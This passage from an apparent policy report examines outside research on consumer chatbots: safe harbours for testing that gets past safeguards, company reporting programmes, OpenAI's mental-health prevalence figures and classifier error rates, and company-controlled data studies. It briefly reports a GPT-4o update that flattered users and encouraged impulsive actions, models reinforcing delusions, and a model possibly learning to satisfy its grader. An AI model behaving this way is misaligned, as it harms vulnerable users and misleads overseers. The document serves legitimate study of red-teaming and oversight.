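- leave other people's data alone, and if a flaw exposes some, stop testing, report it and delete all copies.

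Most of these rules come from computer security, and some don't suit consumer chatbots well. Advance approval through API keys would not help someone who needs to test the app. If testers registered their app accounts in advance, the company would know which teenage users were fake and could treat them differently. Letting testers appeal after a suspension avoids both problems. The 90-day delay makes more sense for a security hole, which attackers could exploit before the company repairs it. If alerts to parents don't work, publishing this doesn't help attackers, and a delay leaves parents relying on the alerts for another three months.

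### Company access programmes

Some companies already invite outsiders to test their models or give selected researchers deeper access, sometimes with free credits. Longpre and colleagues welcome these programmes but don't consider them a substitute for a safe harbour, because the company decides who gets in. They report a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps. Applicants without connections may hear nothing, or be rejected without reasons. This may be partly because companies assign too few staff to a long queue of applications. But a company can also favour people who share its outlook, and those it selects have a reason to remain agreeable.

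Invitations to test can also be limited in scope. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI vets the members of its network of outside testers, commissions their work and decides whom to send it to. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, which may be enough for an expert to comment on a particular risk but not to run a test as large as Common Sense Media's.

A researcher outside these programmes has to wait for an answer or break the rules. Even a well-run programme would be of little use to a newspaper or parents' group that wants to see what an ordinary customer sees, because the testers would have to announce the test first.

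### What companies accept now

In 2023 several leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report "issues and vulnerabilities". Most of the schemes that followed are bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, mainly security flaws such as a way into another user's account. Someone who finds that a chatbot discourages a lonely teenager from seeing friends may have nowhere to report it except a general complaints form. When CCDH sent reports through OpenAI's form, the company answered almost none of them.

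Longpre and colleagues' review of seven developers did not include Character.AI. The table combines their findings with later information on OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence on Google and Meta dates from 2024, so a researcher planning a test would need to check the current terms.

| Company | What the policy covers | Do harms to users count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". In 2024 it extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" | Partly; the boundary was unclear in 2024 |
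| Anthropic | In early 2026, testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, with the timing of publication agreed with the company | Not under this policy, which covers security |
| Google | In 2024, a bug bounty for security flaws | No |
| Meta | In 2024, a bug bounty and a safe harbour for security research, with Meta the sole judge of good faith | No |

OpenAI made its 2024 change after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, so outside pressure can work. In their summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the researchers name one other partial exception, Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" of its API but made no explicit legal promise.

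*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by several of the same authors, calls for standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a way to pass reports on to other companies whose products may share the flaw. The same jailbreak can work on several chatbots, so a private report to one company does not help users of the others.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. It covers good-faith testing for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include a harmful reply to a teenager. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue, even if the researcher bypassed technical measures, and grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. If someone else sues, the company will confirm on request that the research was in good faith. Researchers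 may lose the protection if they demand payment before revealing a flaw, take sensitive data, or copy the system to build a competitor.

HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone what counts as good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. Both recommendations address Longpre and colleagues' complaint about Meta and Anthropic.

Even so, the scheme leaves gaps. Each company has to opt in, and opting in does not expand the products or problems its reporting programme accepts. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but that alone does not mean Anthropic has adopted the AI statement. The promise applies only to research reported to the company, so a journalist who publishes without reporting to the company first may not be covered. It also doesn't mention suspensions, so a company could keep the promise and still close the tester's account. That falls short of Longpre and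 colleagues' technical safe harbour, and of the testing "without retaliation" that state attorneys general have demanded.

### The case against broad immunity

A promise to researchers could also protect people who only claim to be researchers. Someone banned for seeking weapon instructions could say he was testing the filter, and his prompts alone might not prove otherwise. Honest tests can also do harm by revealing personal data from a model's training material, and a test that gets past a suicide safeguard may produce a detailed plan that would be dangerous to publish. Testing also uses computing power that the company pays for. The Copyright Office said these costs might affect companies' ability to offer free or cheap services, and that it would have to weigh them, along with abuse, before exempting research on servers that researchers have no legal right to use.

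Supporters of a safe harbour reply that protection can depend on a person's conduct, which a court can judge afterwards. Someone who keeps other users' data or publishes a dangerous exploit too early would lose the protection, and malicious users would face the same legal risks as before. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends "targeted" safe harbours for researchers and auditors who follow established best practices, designed to leave no gap in liability. Researchers can also limit the danger from harmful material by withholding chatbots' outputs, shortening them or printing only a few examples, as they did in the studies that the Copyright Office reviewed.

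This answer works well for lawsuits, because a court has time to examine what the tester did. It works less well for suspensions, because a company that sees an account asking for weapon instructions has to act at once. Longpre and colleagues concede that telling researchers from abusers is the hard part of a technical safe harbour. The company could suspend the account first and restore it after a prompt review, which would delay an honest researcher but not give an abuser continued access. Even that precaution seems unnecessary for many tests of consumer chatbots. For example, a researcher who pretends to be a 14-year-old and asks about extreme diets poses little danger to anyone else.

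Companies can't waive the criminal law, however. In some jurisdictions it can be a crime to knowingly prompt a system for certain material, especially images or video, even to prove that the product will generate it. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidelines for such tests and, where appropriate, to protect the people who run them, which may require legislation.

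## What data would it take to check a company's claim about its users?

Public tests can estimate how often a chatbot replies badly to a risky message, but only the company can count how many users send such messages. The best-known count is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also said that an update to its default model had cut poor responses by 65 to 80 per cent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that these percentages represented 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

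### The published figures

OpenAI reported on three kinds of conversation. The third kind shows signs of emotional reliance, meaning that the user is attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
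| Fall in poor responses in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI's measures of improvement use different baselines. For real traffic, OpenAI compared the new model with the version of GPT-5 it released on 15 August. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. The automated tests used the August version, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models graded the answers.

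OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model with different weaknesses would do better on such a test even if it failed just as often overall, so the jump from 27 to 92 per cent probably exaggerates the improvement for ordinary users. On two of OpenAI's older self-harm tests, the same update raised scores much less, from 87 to 93 per cent and from 80.5 to 89 per cent.

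More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, but some wrote model answers or gave general advice, and OpenAI did not say how many graded responses. The graders reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Whether that is good agreement depends on how many responses were bad. If half were bad, two people guessing at random would agree 50 per cent of the time, so the clinicians did noticeably better than chance. If only one in five was bad, two people guessing in that proportion would agree 68 per cent of the time, so the clinicians did only slightly better than chance.

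Readers can't tell which case applies, because OpenAI published the clinicians' results only as percentage falls. It did the same for real traffic. A 65 per cent fall there could mean that poor responses went from 20 in 100 to 7, or from 2 in 100 to 0.7.

### Whom the figures cover

OpenAI did not specify which week it meant by "users active in a given week". It also did not say whether someone with two accounts counted twice, or whether the total included business accounts and people who had not logged in.

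The weekly share also can't be compared directly with yearly surveys, such as the one Platformer cites, in which 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but 62 million if they were different people each week.

Errors in identifying teenagers can also distort any breakdown by age. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) puts the error rate of ChatGPT's age prediction above 10 per cent. Suppose that one user in ten is under 18 and the software misjudges 10 per cent of teenagers and 10 per cent of adults. Out of 100 users, it would label 18 as teenagers, and nine of those would be adults. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's later claim that fewer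 than 2 per cent of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. To check that claim, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI decided who was a teenager.

### Where the category begins

OpenAI's two figures on suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Someone who writes "I wish I could just not wake up" probably counts towards the second figure but not the first. One person can also show signs of more than one problem, so adding up the three shares of users would count some people twice.

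A change of definition can alter a result more than a change in users' behaviour. *Defining mental health use of AI* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study in which McBain's team had a language model classify 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations. Using the same conversations and classifier, the researchers found that 0.21 per cent were about mental health when they required an identifiable person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90 per cent when any mental-health content was enough.

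Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) report in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* that published estimates of the share of AI users who turn to it for mental health range from 3 to 70 per cent. They settle on about 27 per cent but warn that the field has no standard categories. None of these figures contradicts OpenAI's 0.15 per cent, because they measure different things. An outsider would need OpenAI's labelling instructions, with invented examples of borderline cases, to know what its figure measures.

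### How classifier errors change the result

OpenAI's count depends on an automated system that flags conversations. Four terms describe how well such a classifier works:

- **Prevalence** is the true share of users who belong in the category.
- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of those users whom the classifier flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of all other users whom it correctly leaves unflagged.
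- **Precision** is the share of flagged users who really belong in the category.

The measured rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

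*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade text. OpenAI published neither sensitivity nor specificity, and did not say whether it had already corrected its 0.15 per cent. If that is the raw share of flagged users, the true rate could be any of these:

| | Specificity 99.8% | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
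| Sensitivity 50% | below zero | 0.10% | 0.28% |
| Sensitivity 80% | below zero | 0.06% | 0.18% |
| Sensitivity 95% | below zero | 0.05% | 0.15% |

If a classifier's sensitivity is 80 per cent, raising its specificity by less than a tenth of a percentage point changes the estimate from 500,000 people a week to 1.4 million, because almost all users are people it could wrongly flag. A classifier that flags 0.15 per cent of users flags 1,500 in every million. With 99.9 per cent specificity, about 1,000 of those flags would be wrong and 500 correct. With 99.99 per cent specificity, about 100 would be wrong and 1,400 correct.

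The results below zero are impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the formula gives a negative answer when the measured rate is lower than the false-alarm rate. That means either the assumed specificity is wrong for those users or chance has distorted the count. OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent for psychosis and mania would give a negative answer at any specificity below 99.93 per cent.

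Few classifiers have a published record nearly that good. The one McBain's team used had a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent when tested against 370 hand-coded conversations. Correcting the broad figure of 4.90 per cent for those error rates gives a true rate just below zero, which is impossible, so specificity must have been higher on the full set of conversations. That is plausible because a sample of 370 gives only an imprecise estimate of specificity. If specificity was 97 per cent, the corrected figure would be 2.3 per cent, less than half the published one.

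OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, it has to accept some false positives, as with a medical test for a rare disease. That describes the trade-off fairly, but without the error rates readers can't tell whether 0.15 per cent is too high or too low. Readers need error rates to check any company's claim about a rare event.

A grader with low sensitivity can also make a product look safer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI grader that caught about a fifth of known types of fault in customer-service conversations, and in one test reported no faults. If such a grader reports a fault rate near zero, outsiders can infer almost nothing about the true rate.

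The error rates also have to be measured per user if the claim is about users. Suppose OpenAI's classifier wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of harmless conversations, and OpenAI counts a user if any of their conversations that week is flagged. A user with 50 harmless conversations then has a 0.5 per cent chance of being counted by mistake, more than three times the published rate. Heavy users would be wrongly counted more often than light users, so they would seem more troubled even if the two groups were the same.

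### Labelling a random sample

Measuring a specificity as high as 99.99 per cent seems to require a great deal of labelling. By the 3/*n* rule, clinicians would have to check 30,000 unaffected users and find no false alarms to show that specificity is at least that high.

Reading the flagged cases is much quicker. In the example with 80 per cent sensitivity, about 33 per cent of flagged users really belong in the category if specificity is 99.9 per cent, and 93 per cent do if it is 99.99 per cent. Clinicians could tell which specificity is right by reading the conversations of 100 randomly chosen flagged users.

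Sensitivity takes more work to measure, because the users the classifier missed are scattered among everyone else. In the more accurate version of the example, about one unflagged user in 2,900 would be a missed case. An auditor could sample mainly from users who scored just below the classifier's threshold, then weight the results to represent everyone. The sample would still need some users with very low scores, or the auditor would miss the kinds of distress that the classifier fails to recognise.

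Random selection matters because error rates from a convenience sample may not hold elsewhere. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that if a labeller does worse on widely seen or high-risk material, a correction based on error rates from a convenience sample will also be distorted. Anthropic has published a check of one of its own classifiers against human raters, which is more than OpenAI did here, but it used conversations that people had opted to share, and people in a suicidal crisis may be less willing to share theirs.

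The company should also publish the counts behind its error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, does this for a classifier that correctly identified 61 of 70 positive cases and 91 of 94 negative ones. Readers can calculate a margin of error from those counts, but not from "87 per cent" alone. The margin matters most for weak classifiers, because the denominator of the correction formula is close to zero for these and small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

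### Comparing before and after

In the week the figures appeared, Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, objected that the company had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether matters had improved. He was writing in the New York Times, in an article reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He wanted proof before OpenAI relaxed its rules on erotic content, a plan it dropped in March 2026. He also called for regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter.

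OpenAI compared its models' responses with August's but gave no earlier figure for users. It may not have had one. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, another New York Times reprint, reports that OpenAI was not searching conversations for self-harm or distress when disturbing exchanges became common earlier in 2025. But if OpenAI kept older conversations, it could run its current classifier over them. It has since described AI judges that diagnose problems across millions of conversations, so the labelling should be feasible.

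Using the same classifier for both periods removes part of the error. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that false alarms cancel when one measured rate is subtracted from the other, provided sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The remaining difference is smaller than the true change but has the right sign.

That cancellation doesn't apply to percentage falls. If poor responses fell from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the true fall would be 80 per cent. A grader with 80 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity would report a fall from 9.8 to 3.6 per cent, or only 64 per cent. OpenAI's 65 per cent could therefore understate the improvement.

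The scores could also overstate the new model's improvement. OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the new model may have learned to write replies that meet the guides, and therefore pass the grader, but help users less than the scores indicate. The grader would then miss more of the new model's failures than of the old one's, and the errors would no longer cancel out. To rule that out, clinicians would have to label replies from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

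Outsiders can partly check the claim about responses without any user data. In August 2026 Transluce published an evaluation of more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o and two other older models. These results support the direction of OpenAI's claim. They can't confirm the 65 per cent figure, which refers to real traffic, and they provide no evidence about the 0.15 per cent figure.

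In its later posts on the subject, OpenAI has not updated its estimates of the share of users affected. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described new tests and lawsuits. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported 50 per cent better performance in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Even a proper series of such shares would need careful reading. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February. If the number showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 1.2 million, their share would have fallen from 0.15 to 0.13 per cent because ChatGPT had more users, not because anyone was safer. OpenAI has also warned that later measurements may not be comparable with these because its definitions and tools will change. It could address this by running the old and new classifiers side by side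 for a few weeks and publishing both results.

### From prevalence to cause

Prevalence is the share of users in distress, and the 0.15 per cent is consistent with ChatGPT having either caused or relieved that distress. Some of those people would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have felt better or worse after the conversation. A rise in the share could even be good news if more people in crisis were confiding in a chatbot that then sent them to a doctor.

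Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times finding that nearly 50 people had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and that nine of them were hospitalised and three died. Such cases point to possible harm and justify an investigation, but they can't show how many crises would have happened without the chatbot.

Chat logs can help check part of a company's claim about its users. Jared Moore, a researcher who had tested chatbots with simulated users, told Tech Policy Press (*We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*) that he wanted to see how problems appear in people's actual conversations. Unlike a simulation with a scripted user, a log can show whether the user or the chatbot first suggested, for example, that the neighbours were spies, and whether the chatbot then agreed.

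Chat logs alone can't show that a chatbot harmed or helped anyone. A log ends when the user stops typing. Someone who goes silent after receiving a helpline number may have called it, fallen asleep or attempted suicide. The log also doesn't show how the same person would have fared without the chatbot. A user who writes "you saved my life" may be right, but can't know what would have happened otherwise. And if people who are already unwell talk to ChatGPT for longer, heavy users will show more distress in the logs even if the conversations have no effect.

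To show that a chatbot caused a change in its users, researchers would also need to know which version each user received. In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. If some users received the update days before others for reasons unrelated to their health, researchers could compare the two groups. They would need both the version assigned to each account and the model that answered each message, because OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. Researchers who looked only at which model answered would find the most distressed users talking to the safer models, and might wrongly conclude that those models caused the distress.

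A randomised comparison is stronger because chance alone decides who gets which version, so the groups should differ in little else. Companies already test product changes this way. Giving people a version the company believes is dangerous would be unethical, but a company that has to release an improvement in stages could choose at random who gets it first.

Such a comparison has to be large. If a serious outcome affects 15 in 10,000 people during the study and a safer model would reduce that to 10, each group would need about 78,000 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few universities could recruit that many, but each group would be only about 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. In 2025, a study by OpenAI and an MIT laboratory produced troubling findings about heavy users. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article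 listed under MIT Media Lab, reports that some people at the company thought the study too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could run a larger study.

Researchers also need data on outcomes from outside the chat. If a new model makes people less willing to mention suicide, the logs will show fewer suicidal conversations even if the same number of people are suicidal. Researchers could ask participants for permission to send follow-up surveys or consult health records. Surveys alone would miss many of the most serious cases, since someone in hospital is unlikely to fill one in.

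### What researchers should ask for

The ranking below starts with the data that would most help readers interpret the published figures with little risk to privacy. Most items are totals and documents, which a company could release without showing anyone a conversation, though it should withhold totals for groups so small that they might identify someone. The labelled sample is the item that would let outsiders check the company's error rates for themselves. It ranks sixth only because it exposes what people wrote, and it would need a secure way of sharing logs.

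| Rank | Data | What it would settle | Exposes no user's words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensitivity, specificity and precision per user per week, with the counts behind them and whether the published rate is already corrected | Whether 0.15% is too high or too low | Yes |
| 2 | Category definitions and labelling instructions, with invented examples | What the classifier was looking for | Yes |
| 3 | Dates, numbers of users and flagged users, and rules for including accounts | Whom the percentage describes | Yes |
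| 4 | Weekly figures from before and after the change, from one classifier, with actual rates of poor responses | Whether anything improved, and by how much | Yes |
| 5 | Release dates, the share of users on each version, and rules for moving conversations between models | Which product the figures describe | Yes |
| 6 | A random sample of flagged and unflagged users' conversations, labelled by clinicians whom the company does not employ | Whether the error rates in item 1 are right | No |
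| 7 | Results of randomised comparisons, by the version each user was assigned | Whether a version changed what users did in the chat | Yes |
| 8 | Surveys or health records for people in those comparisons, with their consent | Whether a version changed what happened to them afterwards | Yes, if researchers receive no chat text, but health data needs protection of its own |

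## Can a study be trusted when the company runs the data pipeline?

Most items on that list would reach outsiders as totals the company had calculated. Companies already publish research of this kind, some of it with university co-authors. In a typical study, company staff choose a set of conversations, a language model labels them, and outsiders see only counts and percentages. Often no human reads the conversations. That protects users, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from comparing a label with the conversation it describes.

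### From conversations to totals

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. It works in five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation by answering a question, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings into clusters.
3. It discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations.
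4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Analysts then browse the clusters. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a sample of a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at more than 10 per cent of the total.

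To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio recovered the right categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which wander more. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, the team found no private information in the final clusters, though this does not guarantee the same result for other conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, treats the system's safeguards as a target for attack.

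The minimum cluster size protects people with unusual problems, but it can also hide those problems from researchers. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and a dangerous kind of exchange occurs in one conversation in 5,000. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 20 examples, too few to form a cluster, while a sample of a million would contain about 200. The company's decision about how much data to process therefore partly determines whether such a pattern shows up.

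### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used two methods to study how people's emotional lives and ChatGPT use affect each other. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) applied 25 classifiers to more than three million real conversations to look for signs such as a user seeking comfort or ChatGPT using a pet name. OpenAI's staff did this analysis, and MIT's researchers advised on an accompanying survey.

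The logs came from users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud. One group was people who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day, and the other was a random sample of voice users. Even among the heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

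The survey drew 4,076 replies. Users who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the labels measure something real. But that comparison includes only about 400 people. The survey also appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other half of the project, a randomised trial. Of the 2,539 people enrolled, 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

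People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but the differences were small. Each standard deviation of extra daily use was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness on a four-point scale and 0.10 points more dependence on a five-point scale. Participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that the extra time caused the differences. It also had no group without a chatbot, so changes over the month could have come from the season or the holidays.

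After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the type of chatbot also affected how long people used it, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for time therefore removes some of the voice's effect, which makes this weaker evidence than a comparison based on random assignment alone.

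The trial corrected an impression that OpenAI's logs alone might have given, that voice makes conversations more emotional. In an early comparison of about 400,000 real conversations, most classifiers for emotional content flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. When the trial assigned formats at random, text conversations had the most emotional content. Phang and colleagues think that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

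### Where the company's choices matter

A company can shape a study's result without falsifying anything, starting with the choice of question. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines what people use ChatGPT for and its economic value. Six of its seven authors had an OpenAI affiliation. It reports that 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and describes the share for companionship and emotional issues as "fairly small". But people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9 per cent is about 50 million a day, which a researcher interested in loneliness would probably not call small.

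The choice of sample matters too. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. They excluded users who gave their age as under 18, had opted out of having their messages used for training, or were not logged in, as well as deleted conversations and closed or banned accounts. Several of these exclusions respect users' wishes, but people may be more likely to delete a conversation about a divorce than one about a spreadsheet. If the missing groups sent a fifth of all messages, and 5 per cent of those were about relationships, the true share would be 2.5 per cent.

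The labels also limit what the 1.9 per cent figure covers. The classifier put each message into one of 24 categories, adapted from a scheme that OpenAI's researchers used to track which capabilities people asked for. A request for help with a letter to an estranged sister could count as "personal writing", and a question about panic attacks as "health, fitness, beauty, or self-care", in which case neither would be part of the 1.9 per cent. Classifier errors, discussed above, add to this uncertainty.

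The percentages also combine different versions of ChatGPT. The sample covers more than a year, during which ChatGPT used several models and OpenAI sometimes changed the chatbot's hidden instructions. If one version encouraged more emotional conversations than another, the average would hide the difference.

Company staff also see the results first and can influence whether and when anyone else sees them. Fang and colleagues registered their questions and hypotheses before the trial, so readers can check whether the study addressed them. A company could also register its log studies, though registration would be less useful if its staff had already looked at the data.

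In *6 principles for independent research in a digital world*, Lancieri, Peukert and Tucker (2026) argue that companies should have no power to vet or block findings. They want journals to publish the terms on which researchers obtained data, and to reject papers that a company could review before publication unless their authors disclose and explain the arrangement. Disclosure would help readers judge a published paper, but it wouldn't reveal studies that the company dropped.

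### What outsiders can repeat

All four studies give enough detail for others to reuse some of their methods. They can run several of the tests on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share.

| Study | What outsiders can repeat | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues, log analysis | Apply the published classifier prompts to other conversations | Check the labels on the original three million conversations |
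| Fang and colleagues, trial | Recruit new participants and use the same questionnaires, topics and voice instructions | Configure ChatGPT accounts as OpenAI did, or bring back the version it supplied |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Apply the published prompts to WildChat and compare the results with 100,000 labelled messages that the team released | Redraw the sample, or measure what the exclusions removed |
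| Tamkin and colleagues | Build a similar system and run it on WildChat | Recreate the clusters from Claude's users |

The trial is the easiest study to repeat, but paying $100 to each person who finished cost about $98,000. Outsiders can test whether a log study's classifier works on public conversations, but they have to take the published percentages on trust.

### Facebook, Instagram and the 2020 election

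Academics had already negotiated much better terms with Facebook, now Meta, which agreed in 2020 to a joint study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, a co-author of the six principles, led the academic team and chose 15 colleagues. In its announcement, Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers would register their plans in advance and publish in open-access journals. It also planned to release data, with identities removed, so that others could check the work.

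According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It couldn't censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. MIT's researchers had far less control over OpenAI's log analysis.

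Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent observer. He attended 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* quotes his conclusion that this "is not independent at all".

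Wagner explained why in Hendrix's *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). The academics had declined to become temporary Meta employees, so they had no access to the raw data. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen. They could test existing options, such as a feed that shows the newest posts first, but Meta wouldn't let them invent new ones.

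The outside researchers also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and understood that Meta had refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used that data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

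Meta also influenced the order of the papers. The first four appeared in July 2023, nearly three years after the election. Meta's researchers had recommended starting with the on-platform experiments, which they thought least likely to show large effects. These were also the quickest to analyse, so Wagner didn't conclude that Meta was trying to bury bad news. Still, the early headlines largely cleared Facebook. A working paper listed in the centre's *US 2020 Election Study* is dated April 2025, more than four years after the election. It reports that people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the vote felt slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety.

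Nick Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the first papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal, saying that no serious scholar had claimed social media was the only cause. The research agreement gave the academics control of their papers, but Meta could still give the public its own interpretation of them.

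In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) compared users who got the newest posts first with users who kept the normal algorithm. The newest-first group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content, which seemed to count in the algorithm's favour. But Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced the misinformation people saw during the experiment.

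Suppose, using invented figures, that 6 in 100 posts are untrustworthy in a newest-first feed, 7 in 100 under the ordinary algorithm, and 4 in 100 under the emergency version. Researchers comparing the newest-first feed with the emergency version would conclude that the algorithm cuts untrustworthy content by a third, even though the ordinary version increases it.

The original paper's estimates can stand for the months it covered, because it compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm Facebook was running at the time. But they can't show what the algorithm does in a normal month. Although the academics controlled the design of the experiment, Meta controlled the product they used for comparison. A chatbot company could undermine a trial in the same way by changing a filter halfway through, even if the change made users safer. Researchers would need a dated record of every change and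 a contract that gives them the right to see it.

### Privacy as a reason for keeping data inside

Companies have a good argument for not handing over chat logs. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs without expecting a researcher to read what they wrote. Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because a rare disease, a job and a small town may be enough to identify someone. Tamkin and colleagues therefore count information as private if it could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Reading the conversations would also expose reviewers to distressing material.

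Researchers can study conversations more closely when participants consent. Participants in the MIT trial agreed to let researchers analyse their conversations, and OpenAI removed personal information before passing the conversations on. The millions of people in a log study haven't given such specific consent.

Besides protecting privacy, companies hesitate to publish usage data because it could help competitors, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Lancieri and colleagues accuse companies of abusing privacy claims to avoid scrutiny. Outsiders can't always tell which motive a company has, but privacy doesn't explain a refusal to publish error rates or release dates.

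### Ways to let outsiders in

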